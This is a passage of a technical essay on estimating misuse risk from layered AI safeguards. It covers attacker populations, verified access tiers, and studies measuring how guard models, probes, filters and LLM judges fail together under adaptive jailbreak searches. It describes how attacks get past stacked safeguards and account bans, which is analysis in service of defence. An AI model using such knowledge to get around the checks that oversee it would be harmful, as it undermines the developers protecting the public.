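Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards increase the time a novice needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 hazardous requests would take a novice 20 days with an unprotected assistant, and that evading safeguards adds 40 days. The novice then reaches on day 60 the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 20, and many novices will have given up by then. Finally, the risk model subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released the assistant.

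Restricting the risk model to novices depends on an explicit claim that the assistant can't raise risk above the threshold except by helping novices along one particular path. The evidence for this claim is experts' interpretation of the assistant's capability tests. The claim may well be right for a given assistant, but the treatment of all other attackers then depends on one judgement, and the rest of the calculation can't reveal a mistake in it.

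With a second population, every term gets its own value, and the added risk becomes

Σ aₖ × Dₖ × ∫ [p_with,k(t) − p_without,k(t)] fₖ(t) dt

where the two p terms are the chances of success with and without the assistant. It isn't obvious that specialists would dominate this sum, since they can do more without help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 1% and a specialist team's from 30% to 33%. A hundred novice attempts a year then yield 0.9 extra successes, and five specialist attempts yield 0.15. If both kinds of success do equal damage, the novices matter more. If a specialist success does ten times the damage, the specialists do.

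A second population would also need its own testers. The developer's red team, the people paid to get past the safeguards, must be more competent on average than novice attackers. The safety case supports this with hiring criteria, large payments for success, and access to at least the resources that novices have. A team that meets this standard may still be much less capable than a funded group, so its results couldn't serve as a cautious estimate for that group. Even for novices, being more competent on average is a weak guarantee, because the most capable novices are the most likely to succeed.

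The effect of account bans is harder to carry over to new populations. In the safety case, the developer tests bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for weaknesses in the other safeguards. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score. A different red team, working against the identity checks, determines how much time to add for each ban. A ban could delay a novice with one identity for a long time, but it would have barely delayed the malware developer who discarded every account after one conversation.

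Testing filter evasion and ban evasion with different people also doesn't show whether the same attackers are good at both. Suppose half of all attackers need 10 days to evade the filters and half need 50, and the times needed to evade the bans are the same. If the two skills are unrelated, a quarter of attackers can do both within 30 days in total. If the same people are good at both, half can. A developer who added the average ban evasion time, 30 days, to everyone's filter evasion time would conclude that nobody can. The safety case requires a cautious estimate of ban evasion time, though, which for a mixed population means basing it on the quickest evaders.

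Finally, the model treats attempts as independent, although its text acknowledges that people who mean no harm may discover and share a jailbreak that novices then use. The safety case simulates the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works on everything to estimate how long a developer would have to respond. With its example settings, risk crosses the threshold after three months, longer than the one month the developer allows itself. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts. A population of opportunists who start only once misuse becomes easy would raise that rate, and risk would cross the threshold sooner.

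### Access tiers

Most populations have to be inferred, but some appear directly in the logs. Developers have begun to verify certain customers and relax their safeguards for them. OpenAI launched such a programme for security work in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and has one for biology built around a specialised model, which *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes. The security programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's help page sets out what each tier receives, and these four models show the pattern:

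| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

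The exception is for Blue users who work inside an organisation with Red approval. They can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra too.

Approved users get reduced safeguards only on requests for which Daybreak is enabled, and in OpenAI's coding app it is off by default. The same engineer can therefore send one request under standard safeguards and the next under reduced ones. A developer who sorted traffic by account would average two different miss rates, so each population has to be defined by the safeguards in force when the request arrived.

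Permission to use a tier doesn't guarantee a user's intent. Suppose verified users send 20,000 hazardous requests a year, of which 10 come from someone using a stolen account. If the 19,990 legitimate requests pass half the time with an L of 1, they contribute about 10,000 units to the total. If the thief's 10 requests pass 80% of the time with an L of 5,000, they contribute 40,000. Each tier therefore needs at least two populations, its intended users and anyone who gets in by other means. The entry requirements affect the size of the second group. OpenAI requires individual applicants to verify their identity and register a physical security key, and existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to comply or lose access.

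Estimates also have to be updated when access tiers change. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program went from one level of access to three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. A miss rate measured on the old verified population can't be applied to any of the new ones without a new test.

A developer may know a tier's size but have no stored requests to sample from organisations in it that have Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep their traffic. An older version of Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded such organisations from the programme, whereas OpenAI treats Zero Data Retention and tier membership as separate matters.

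### Divisions that go wrong

The most damaging mistake is to define a population by whether a safeguard fired. For example, a developer might count everyone the output classifier flagged as an attacker, because that list already exists. The classifier's miss rate for attackers would then be zero by definition. In the running example, the classifier stops 600 of the 1,000 adaptive requests and misses 400. Those 400 do nearly all the harm, but this definition would put them in the incidental population with the nurses. Using a list of banned accounts causes a milder version of the same problem. Whoever assigns users to populations needs some evidence that doesn't come from the safeguards being tested, such as an investigator's reading of a random sample of traffic.

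Classifying users by their number of attempts can introduce the same circularity less visibly. Suppose the developer calls a user adaptive after three requests for the same forbidden thing. An attacker who succeeds on the first or second try and then stops never qualifies. If each try has a 40% chance of success, this rule excludes 64% of attackers, and the rest have, by definition, failed their first two tries. The safeguards will therefore look much stronger against persistent people than they are.

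Users also move between populations. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The returning operation also used other companies' AI tools. An attacker who returns after a ban knows more about the safeguards than before. It helps to assign each request to a population based on what the user had done by then, so that one person's early requests can count as opportunistic and later ones as adaptive. Sorting by the user's whole history would treat the early requests as if the user already knew what they learned later.

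A category can also be too broad to have one miss rate. "Malicious users" would group OpenAI's romance scammers with its state-linked propagandists, and "cyber requests" covers everything from code review to attack tools. Clymer and colleagues face this problem when choosing test requests, because a threat with many routes to harm is hard to represent in one set. They suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to innocent work, so that anyone who can't get help with it probably can't get help with the others. Similarly, a developer who can't split a broad population any further could apply the miss rate from its easiest route to the whole group. The estimate would be too high for most of the group's requests, but it wouldn't understate the miss rate for the easiest route, as an average would.

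## Measuring whether safeguards fail together

Once developers have sorted hazardous requests into populations, they need a joint miss rate for each one. Few people have measured how AI safeguards fail together, and two studies from 2026 come closest. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and then as a single stack. Chenglin Yang, in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared the mistakes of five checks on AI agents' actions when nobody was adapting to the checks.

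### Three meanings of joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed explain why a developer can't find J for an input classifier and an output classifier by attacking each one separately and comparing the lists of harmful topics on which the attacks succeed. An attacker may get a question past the first classifier with one wording and past the second with another. The topic then appears on both lists, although no single request has passed both classifiers.

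They therefore separate three quantities. The last column of this table applies their distinction to the populations in the running example.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Population it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Topics on which both layers are vulnerable | Attack each layer separately and compare the topics that succeed | Adaptive, but only as a guide to which topics are easy |
| Joint failure on the same input | Run the same requests past every layer | Incidental and opportunistic, using their own requests |
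| What passes the assembled stack | Attack all the layers at once | Adaptive |

Incidental users and opportunists send fixed texts, even when an opportunist pastes in someone else's trick. The developer can therefore measure J by running a collection of such texts through all the layers. An adaptive attacker's text depends on how the layers respond, so the developer can measure how often that text passes only by having someone attack the complete system.

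None of these quantities limits the others. In a hypothetical test of two layers on 100 topics, separate attacks defeat each layer on the same 60 topics. If each layer catches every wording that got past the other, J is zero on those texts. But an attacker who faces both layers might find another wording that passes both, on ten of those topics or on all 60.

### The same safeguard against different users

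Alotaibi and Ahmed used two publicly downloadable models from 2023: Vicuna, whose refusals are easy to overcome, and Llama 2, which is more resistant. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They attacked with an automated search, which was given the identity of the safeguard in place, and ran it three separate times for each request. A language model graded the answers as harmful or not.

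Their seven safeguards include a guard model, which classifies both requests and answers, and two probes, which read the target model's internal activity at different depths. Two more inspect the text of the request, and one of these rejects text to which the target model assigns a low probability. The sixth is an added instruction that encourages refusal. The seventh tries several slightly altered copies of a request and uses the majority response.

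They also tested two kinds of request that involve less effort: the harmful request in plain words, and the same request with one ready-made trick reused unchanged. These are the rates at which Vicuna gave a harmful answer:

| Added safeguard | Plain wording | Reused trick | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Improbable-text filter | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Instruction to refuse | 3% | 13% | 75% |
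| Altered-copies check | 3% | 5% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The columns run from least to most effort, though the plain requests don't represent incidental users because the benchmark's requests are openly harmful. At the same setting, the improbable-text filter missed none of the requests that carried the reused trick and all 100 that the adaptive search produced. One of the probes blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests and none from the search.

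The guard model's 3% also depends on the attacker. A second search, which worked differently, got past it 19% of the time, even though it evaluated a median of 24 candidate prompts per behaviour and the first search evaluated 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measured strength applies to a particular combination of stack, attacker and target model. A miss rate for the adaptive population will therefore be too low if real attackers have a stronger attack than any used to measure it.

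### Topics that are easy to get past everything

Testing whether two safeguards share a weakness requires a baseline for how closely attack results would correlate if they didn't. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the correlation between unprotected runs. On Vicuna, this averaged 0.620 over three comparisons, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. If two safeguards shared a weakness, the results of attacks on them should correlate more strongly than this.

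No pair's correlation (φ) was clearly above 0.620. In the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five of these pairs exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026, and the 95% interval around one pair's φ was typically 0.34 wide. The six pairs with the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11, mainly because the guard model stopped almost everything and left few successes to compare.

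The safeguards don't fail independently, since a φ of 0.6 is far from zero. But about as much correlation appears without any safeguards, so this experiment gives no basis for attributing the correlation to them.

Much of the correlation comes from differences in how hard the topics are. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for these differences, the average φ of the 15 pairs fell by 71% on Vicuna (from 0.585 to 0.171) but by only 34% on Llama 2 (from 0.285 to 0.187). For the second search on Vicuna, it fell by 48%. The share of correlation that difficulty explains therefore has to be measured separately for each model and kind of attack.

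Dividing users into populations doesn't remove this cause, because each population still asks about both easy and hard topics. A developer with enough data could also split each population by topic, but a φ adjusted for difficulty, such as the 0.171, is valid only when used with miss rates for topics of similar difficulty.

Similar training may add to the correlation between failures. Researchers have begun to repeat Knight and Leveson's programming experiment with AI agents as programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports one repetition in which 48 programs passed the entry test, compared with 27 in the original. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, two repetitions from 2026 found substantial joint failure.

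### Layers that see the same requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. On Vicuna, two of the safeguards had a φ of exactly 1, but this isn't proof of a shared weakness, because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on whatever Vicuna answered. The researchers discovered this because they had also scored Vicuna on the same prompts with no safeguard.

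The same comparison on Llama 2 revealed a different misleading result. One probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its record of harmful answers was almost identical to the unprotected model's (correlation 0.965). Most of the blocked prompts would have failed without the probe, so a developer who credited it with stopping 64% of attacks would be counting refusals the model would have made anyway.

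All 800 prompts came from attacks, so they can't be used to estimate J for people who aren't attacking anything. Yang's test is closer to that situation, although it concerns AI agents and not chat users. It uses 1,119 actions an agent might take on a computer, 560 of them dangerous enough that a safeguard should block them. Of the five safeguard layers, one compares each action with handwritten text patterns, and the other four are language models acting as judges, three from the same company.

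For two of the pairs, the misses on the 560 dangerous actions were as follows:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses expected under independence | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | about 8 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | about 6 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |

Assuming independence gives nearly the right joint miss rate for the rule layer and the judge, but a rate that is too low by a factor of almost five for the two judges. The other pairs follow the same pattern. φ lies between −0.04 and 0.04 when one layer is the rule layer, and between 0.15 and 0.60 when both are judges. Yang also calculates how many independent layers of the same average strength would have the same joint miss rate as each pair. Two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 such layers, and the rule layer with a judge is equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

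Using a second judge from a different company didn't help much. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, its φ with the other four judges was between 0.27 and 0.44. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine language models, with an average φ of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

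Improving a layer can also leave J unchanged. Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth. If the layers missed actions independently, J would have fallen by about a fifth too. But the number of joint misses with each judge stayed the same, because the judges had already caught every dangerous action that the new rules caught.

### What gets past the whole stack

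For the adaptive population, the result that matters comes from attacking all the layers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their safeguards together on Vicuna, leaving out the guard model because it stopped too much for a useful comparison. The figures below compare the result with three estimates a developer could make from separate tests. The first row is the product of the six published success rates, and the other rows come from the study.

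| Estimate or measurement for the six-layer stack | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Product of the separate rates (independence) | 14% |
| Behaviours on which all six failed in separate attacks | 47% |
| Direct attack on the stack | 57% |
| Best single layer (worst-case dependence) | 65% |

The direct result is four times the independence estimate and much closer to the worst case. The 47% estimate is also too low, which is more interesting because it already allows for some topics being easy everywhere. The same happened with all four pairs of safeguards that were attacked directly, and with the six-layer stack on Llama 2, where the estimate from separate attacks was 1.3% and the direct attack succeeded 6.3% of the time.

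Each of the four pairs did slightly worse than its stronger member alone, by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they could also be real. The smallest single miss rate is an upper limit on J only when every layer faces the same requests, and here each attack produced its own.

Layers can also change one another's behaviour. The added instruction changes the model's prompt, and the altered-copies check changes the request itself, so later layers receive different input than they did in separate tests. The effect was clearest on harmless requests, where the full seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself.

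The comparison is uninformative when the guard model is included. The direct attack on Vicuna succeeded 2.3% of the time, the rate predicted from the separate attacks was 1.7%, and the guard model alone let through 3.0%. On Llama 2, none of 300 attempts succeeded, but these covered the same 100 behaviours three times, so they provide less evidence than attempts at 300 different behaviours would. As Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge, this kind of analysis is informative only where safeguards are weak. This seriously limits its use to developers with good safeguards.

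The result also depends on how well the attacker searches. In an earlier version of the study, results from the separate attacks on Vicuna implied that 19% of behaviours would get past the six layers, but the direct attack got none through. Those figures would have suggested that estimates from separate tests are too cautious. The current version reports a 57% success rate against a six-layer stack of the same kinds of safeguard on the same model, probably in large part because its search is stronger.

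The correlations for the 15 pairs also changed between versions, from a range of 0.30 to 0.75 in the earlier version to 0.49 to 0.65 in the current one. Yang quotes the earlier range. In the earlier version, different searches shared random numbers, which can make two safeguards look correlated only because the search repeated itself. Anyone citing a figure from this study should check which version it came from.

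### How much a split explains

Splitting the data into more uniform groups should remove any correlation that comes from mixing unlike cases. This can be tested on Yang's actions, which come from three collections. For the two judges in the table, the odds that one misses a dangerous action are about 15 times higher if the other missed it than if the other caught it. Comparing actions only within the same collection lowers this to about 13, so mixing the collections explains little of the judges' tendency to miss the same actions.

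Splitting the data by collection has the opposite effect for the rule layer. The rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions in the smallest collection and 6% in the other two combined. The published figures imply that the judge paired with it in the table missed one of the smallest collection's 87 dangerous actions and 12% of those in the other two. Because the rule layer's miss rate was higher where the judge's was lower, the two rates covary negatively between collections, which lowers the correlation in the pooled data.

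The pooled miss rates gave eight expected joint misses, and seven were observed, so the pair seemed slightly better than independent. Multiplying the two miss rates separately within the smallest collection and within the other two combined, then adding the expected counts, gives about four. The observed number is nearly twice that, but with only seven joint misses, the apparent correlation could be due to chance.

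Collections are a crude way to divide cases by difficulty. Yang also scored each action by how many of the other layers missed it, then calculated how much of the judges' excess joint failure this score explained. When the score counted only the other two judges, it explained 53.9% or 61.8% of the excess, depending on the definition of a miss. Including the rule layer lowered the shares to 31.8% and 48.1%, because its misses carry little information about which actions the judges find hard. The data can't establish which version of the score is right. The rest of the excess could come from a weakness that the judges share, or from differences in difficulty that the score failed to capture.

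Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. The test required strong evidence that a miss by one layer at most doubles or halves the odds of a miss by the other. No pair met this standard, and three of the four pairs had too little data to meet it even if their failures were perfectly independent. A looser standard, a φ below 0.30, proved useless because two clearly correlated judges also met it.

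The rule layer and a judge were also less independent on another team's test set of 558 risky pieces of code, where every layer missed more than half. Their failures were about halfway between completely dependent and independent. Most of the joint failures beyond what independence would predict were associated with how difficult the code was, a much larger share than for pairs of judges.

Differences between user populations could explain most of a correlation between safeguard failures, or very little of it. Splitting the data by population could also reveal a correlation that the pooled data had hidden. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation on requests from each population separately.

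### Errors in the measurements

The grader is one source of error. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their automated grader the same answer twice, its verdict on whether the answer was harmful changed 4.7% of the time. One of them also labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly ones that were difficult to grade automatically, and the grader had labelled as harmful only 69% of the answers that the human considered harmful. The grader had also declined to judge 240 of about 8,000 answers, and a second grader labelled most of those 240 as harmful. Counting the 240 as harmless would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points.

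Random grading mistakes usually make two layers look less correlated than they are. If the grader always overlooks one kind of harmful answer, it hides the same misses in both layers. The main conclusion still held when human labels replaced the grader's, since no pair of safeguards agreed more than unprotected runs did. But a misuse estimate needs the value of J as well as a comparison between pairs, and grading mistakes affect that value more than they affect the comparison.

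The definition of a miss can matter more than the choice of grader. Some of Yang's judges could refer an action to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. Changing the definition reversed five of the study's conclusions. For a misuse estimate, a referral should count as a catch only if someone reviews the request before the user gets the answer.

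Model updates are a third problem. One judge missed 95 dangerous actions in the main run, but an earlier version of the same model missed only 21 in a later test. For another judge, the provider switched to an older version in 50 of 112 batches, mostly without any visible sign. The older version handled 69 of the 87 dangerous actions in the smallest collection, so comparing that judge's results across collections partly compares the two versions. The contrast between rule pairs and judge pairs reappeared when Yang held the versions constant, so the pattern of correlation was more stable than the miss rates.

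φ can be almost meaningless when there are few misses. In the smallest collection, two judges had a φ of 1 because each had missed only one dangerous action, the same one.

Both studies also used cases written or selected for testing, which may be clearer than real traffic. Yang's smallest collection contains only actions whose label a human and a language model agreed on. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested single requests rather than whole conversations, on small models that were three years old. Their results show how layers can interact, but their rates aren't estimates for a current commercial system.

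### How much data each population needs

In the running example, a test of 1,000 incidental requests would produce about five joint misses if the layers fail independently. Five misses are compatible with a J from about 0.2% to 1.2%, and the upper end is more than twice the product of the miss rates. With 8,000 requests and 40 joint misses, the range narrows to about 0.4% to 0.7%.

The statistics are easier for the adaptive population because attackers often succeed. If 40 of 100 independent tries pass the assembled stack, J is between about 31% and 50%. It is difficult to get tries that resemble those of real attackers. A hundred tries by one tester give much less information than a hundred by different people, because a tester who has found one wording that works will use it again.

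## Choosing a dependence assumption for each population

Few developers will have enough joint test data for every population. For populations without enough, they have to estimate J from the layers' separate miss rates, and the estimate depends on how strongly they assume the layers' failures are correlated.

### The options

For the opportunistic population, whose requests get past the two layers 20% and 10% of the time, the options are:

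| Option | Formula for J | J |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | q₁q₂ | 0.02 |
| Partial dependence through φ | q₁q₂ + φ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)) | 0.036 if φ = 0.133 |
| Partial dependence through β | β × min(q₁, q₂) + (1 − β) × q₁q₂ | 0.036 if β = 0.2 |
| Worst case | min(q₁, q₂) | 0.10 |
| Direct measurement | joint misses ÷ requests tested | whatever the test finds |

β is the fraction of the distance from independence to the worst case. At 0 the formula gives the product of the miss rates, and at 1 it gives the smaller one. The main example used a β of 0.2 for opportunists: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036.

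The same J corresponds to a φ of 0.016 ÷ 0.12, or 0.133. That looks like very little dependence, but with these miss rates φ can't come anywhere near 1. If q₁ is the smaller rate, its maximum is

φmax = √(q₁(1 − q₂) ÷ (q₂(1 − q₁)))

which is 0.667 here. Dividing 0.133 by 0.667 gives 0.2, and for two layers φ ÷ φmax always equals β.

The difference between φ and β matters when two judges' miss rates are far apart. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, two judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions had a φ of 0.43 and, because their miss rates were equal, a β of 0.43 as well. In another pair, one judge missed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and the other missed 95, including 5 of those 8. That pair had a φ of only 0.15 but a β of 0.55. A developer comparing φ would choose the second pair as the more independent one, although the weaker judge caught only 3 of the 8 actions the stronger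 judge missed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports the same kind of reversal in its own experiments and warns against comparing φ between pairs with different failure rates.

Other formulas for partial dependence exist, and some are unsafe. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies powers of the joint rate under independence and the rate of the "worst layer". Its example has four layers with miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. If the worst layer is the one that misses most, full correlation gives a J of 30%, although J can't exceed the smallest rate, 5%. For a correlation of 0.7, the published table lists 8.2%, also above 5%, while the formula would give about 4.3%. *CivicShield* acknowledges that its correlations were assumptions. Any formula for partial dependence should at least return the product of the miss rates under independence and the smallest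 miss rate under full dependence.

### The beta factor in reliability engineering

β takes its name from a standard quantity in reliability engineering. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a study of systems whose parts can fail simultaneously, describes the beta factor as the usual way to quantify dependence between redundant components. Engineers split a component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause events that disable the whole group. The beta factor is the fraction due to common-cause events. It comes from work by Fleming and is the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

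The β used here is a looser version of the engineering beta factor. The engineering version describes a cause of joint failure, whereas this one only places J between two limits and would have the same value whatever made the layers fail together. The engineering version also usually assumes identical components, and *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) makes that assumption explicitly, for simplicity. When miss rates differ, such as 20% and 10%, "a fifth of failures" could mean 4% of requests or 2%, so the formula above applies β to the smaller rate. When the rates are equal, the two versions nearly agree. If both layers miss 10% and the beta factor is 0.2, the engineering version gives a J of about 2.7% and the formula here gives 2.8%.

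It would be a mistake to borrow the engineers' numbers as well, because dependence between AI components can be much stronger. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* puts typical beta factors at 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance. Its scenarios use 5% as realistic, 20% for poorly separated components and 50% as a stress test. Yang's six pairs of AI judges had a β between 0.43 and 0.80 when referrals to a human counted as catches, with no attacker involved. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, two copies of one model, with the first handing work to the second, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Their φ was 0.916, so β was at least that high. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no further detectable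 difference.

The nuclear industry has a more transferable method for cases where nobody has measured joint failures. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in power plants, lists attributes known to help prevent common-cause failure, scores a system on each and calculates β from the scores. A developer could similarly score a pair of safeguards based on whether they share training data, a base model or a definition of what counts as hazardous, and whether they examine the same text. Someone would first have to calibrate the scores against measured joint misses. Until then, the scores would only record opinions, but recording them would still make it harder to choose a convenient β after seeing the total.

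β can also change when the layers do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shared fault disables both layers on 2.2% of opportunistic requests, and that otherwise they miss 18% and 8% independently. J is then about 3.6% and β is 0.2, as in the main example. If the developer improves both layers until they miss only a tenth as many of the other requests, J falls to 2.2% and stops there, because the shared fault remains. A developer who kept the old β would calculate 0.7%. The true β has risen to 0.73.

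Eslamimehr proves the general result that nobody can certify a J below the share of requests that a shared fault affects, however good the individual layers become. The only remedy is to reduce the shared fault, so he concludes that layers should differ in vendor, training data and the kind of input they examine. Yang found a small-scale example when new rules improved the rule layer without removing any joint misses. The layer's φ with one judge rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on the smallest collection, although this rests on only three joint misses.

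### Three or more layers

The formula for β works for any number of layers, with the product taken over all of them. But checking layers in pairs doesn't establish J for the whole stack.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of requests, and every pair jointly misses 1%, as independence predicts. The product for all three is 0.1%. But all three layers could miss the same 1% of requests, so that whatever gets past two of them also gets past the third. J would then be ten times the product, and no pairwise test would detect the dependence. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* examines differences that pairwise rates don't capture by setting several models to the same pairwise beta factor and comparing how they behave in larger groups.

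A developer could fit a statistical model of dependence to the pairs and use it to estimate the rest. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that if the model is wrong about the part nobody measured, collecting more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer until the interval excludes the truth.

It proposes instead calculating the full range of joint rates that the measurements allow. For safeguards, the simplest case needs no special software. If three layers miss 10%, 10% and 5% of requests, J is at most 5%. If a test shows that the first and third layers jointly miss 1%, J can't exceed 1%, because any request that passes all three must pass those two. The developer gets this lower limit without assuming anything about the second layer.

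### When the choice matters

The assumption matters little for weak layers and enormously for strong ones:

| Separate miss rates | Independence | β = 0.2 | Worst case | Worst case ÷ independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 24% | 27.2% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 20% and 10% | 2% | 3.6% | 10% | 5 |
| 10% and 5% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5% | 10 |
| 1% and 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 1% | 100 |

If two layers miss 60% and 40% of an attacker's requests, they protect poorly under either assumption: 24% of requests get past both layers if the misses are independent, and 40% if they overlap as much as possible. The choice of assumption matters much more when each layer misses only 1%, because one hazardous request in 10,000 gets through under independence and one in 100 under complete overlap.

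Partial dependence follows a simple rule. For two layers, J exceeds the product by a factor of

1 + β × (1 ÷ q − 1)

where q is the larger miss rate. When both layers miss 1%, a β of just 0.01 doubles J. A developer who wanted to rule out even that doubling would have to show that J is below 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 requests without a single joint miss. The better the safeguards, the more the estimate relies on independence and the harder independence is to check.

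Long stacks have the same problem. If Dung and Mai's ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. With a β of 0.1, the top of the usual range for well-designed equipment, they all fail together 1% of the time, which is no better than the single good technique they were supposed to replace.

### Which evidence supports which assumption

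A developer can work down this table for each population and stop at the first row that applies:

| Evidence for this population | Value of J |
|---|---|
| A test of the complete stack with enough joint misses for a narrow range | The measured rate, and its upper limit as a cautious alternative |
| A joint test of some of the layers | At most the smallest joint miss rate found |
| Separate miss rates, and a β measured for the same kinds of layers on similar requests | The β formula, with β from the upper end of its range |
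| Separate miss rates only | The smallest miss rate |
| Miss rates from other populations only | None of the formulas applies until someone tests the layers on this population |

Adaptive attackers change their requests based on how the stack responds, so a joint test for them means attacking the assembled stack. In every row, β or J has to come from that row's population, because a value from mixed traffic would count the differences between populations twice.

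The table has no row for independence because the evidence that could justify it is a joint test, and a developer who has one can use the measured J instead. Srivastava would treat two controls as possibly correlated until a test with both degraded shows otherwise, and a test that merely fails to detect a correlation doesn't meet that standard. Assuming independence is still useful for forecasting, for instance to estimate the best a proposed layer could do if its misses were unrelated to the other layers' misses. It is also harmless where the choice of assumption can't affect the decision. In the main example, switching incidental users from independence to the worst case raises the total loss from 2.02 to 2.07 per hazardous request, so a developer could defend either value of J for them without further testing.

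Even a small test can improve on the worst case if it produces no joint misses. As with a single layer, n requests without a joint miss put J below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For the incidental population, whose worst-case J is 5%, a joint test begins to help after 59 such requests. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300, and the test can fail to do so even when J is below 1%. If J is 0.5%, for example, a test of 300 requests has only a 22% chance of producing no joint misses.

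A small test may also fail to justify an estimate below the worst case. Suppose the worst case for the adaptive population is 40%, and 30 of 100 independent attacks pass the complete stack. The 95% range runs from about 21% to 40%, so the developer can't yet claim that attackers succeed less often than in the worst case. With 300 passes in 1,000 attacks, the range would be 27% to 33%, and the developer could safely use 33% instead of 40%.

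### Testing the usual pairing

The main example assumes independence for incidental users and the worst case for attackers. This is a sensible starting point, but either assumption could be wrong.

Incidental users ask about the same difficult subjects, even though they don't coordinate their wording to defeat both layers. Suppose 4% of their hazardous requests concern a topic on which the layers miss 60% and 50% of requests, perhaps because it hardly appeared in the training data. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within that topic and outside it, and that their overall miss rates are still 10% and 5%. J is then 1.4%, almost three times the product of the overall rates. The worst case, 5%, is too high by a factor of about three and a half. A β of about 0.2 therefore describes these users well, while neither extreme does.

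The kind of layer matters as much as the kind of user. Yang's rule layer and judges had a β close to zero on requests that nobody had adapted, while pairs of judges were well over a third of the way to the worst case. In most systems, the model trained to refuse and the output classifier are both language models, so they resemble a pair of judges more than a judge and a list of rules. Assuming independence is therefore probably too optimistic for incidental users of such a system.

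Attackers may not be able to defeat every layer at once. The worst case requires every request that passes the stronger layer to pass the weaker one too. Someone who is good at rewording questions may still fail when the output classifier checks the answer, because the answer must contain the hazardous material to be useful. The success rate of Alotaibi and Ahmed's direct attack on six safeguards was about 84% of the way from the rate expected under independence to the worst-case rate. That attack was automated and used knowledge of which safeguards were in place, so an ordinary attacker who sees only refusals might do worse.

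Even so, the worst case is the better default for attackers because its error is limited. If the true β is 0.84, assuming the worst case overestimates J by at most 19%, while assuming independence for two layers that miss 1% each underestimates J by a factor of more than 80.

All of this assumes that the miss rates were measured against attackers. Otherwise, worst-case dependence is not a conservative assumption. Suppose the developer has tested the layers only on incidental requests, and applies the resulting miss rates of 10% and 5% to every population with worst-case dependence. J for the adaptive population is then 5%, and the estimated total loss is at most 0.32 per hazardous request. With the correct rates of 60% and 40%, even the optimistic assumption of independence for attackers would give a J of 24% and a total of 1.22. The true total in the example is 2.02, so the wrong miss rates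 cause a much larger error than the wrong dependence assumption.

An attacker can also raise the rates after the developer has measured them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's second search got past the same guard model about six times as often as their first, so a worst-case limit based on the first would have been far too low for the second. For an adaptive population, the developer therefore needs to measure each layer's rate with an attack aimed at that layer and at least as strong as those the limit is meant to cover, and to repeat the measurement as attackers improve. The smallest rate is still only an approximate limit, because separate attacks send each layer different requests.

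### The worst case for everybody

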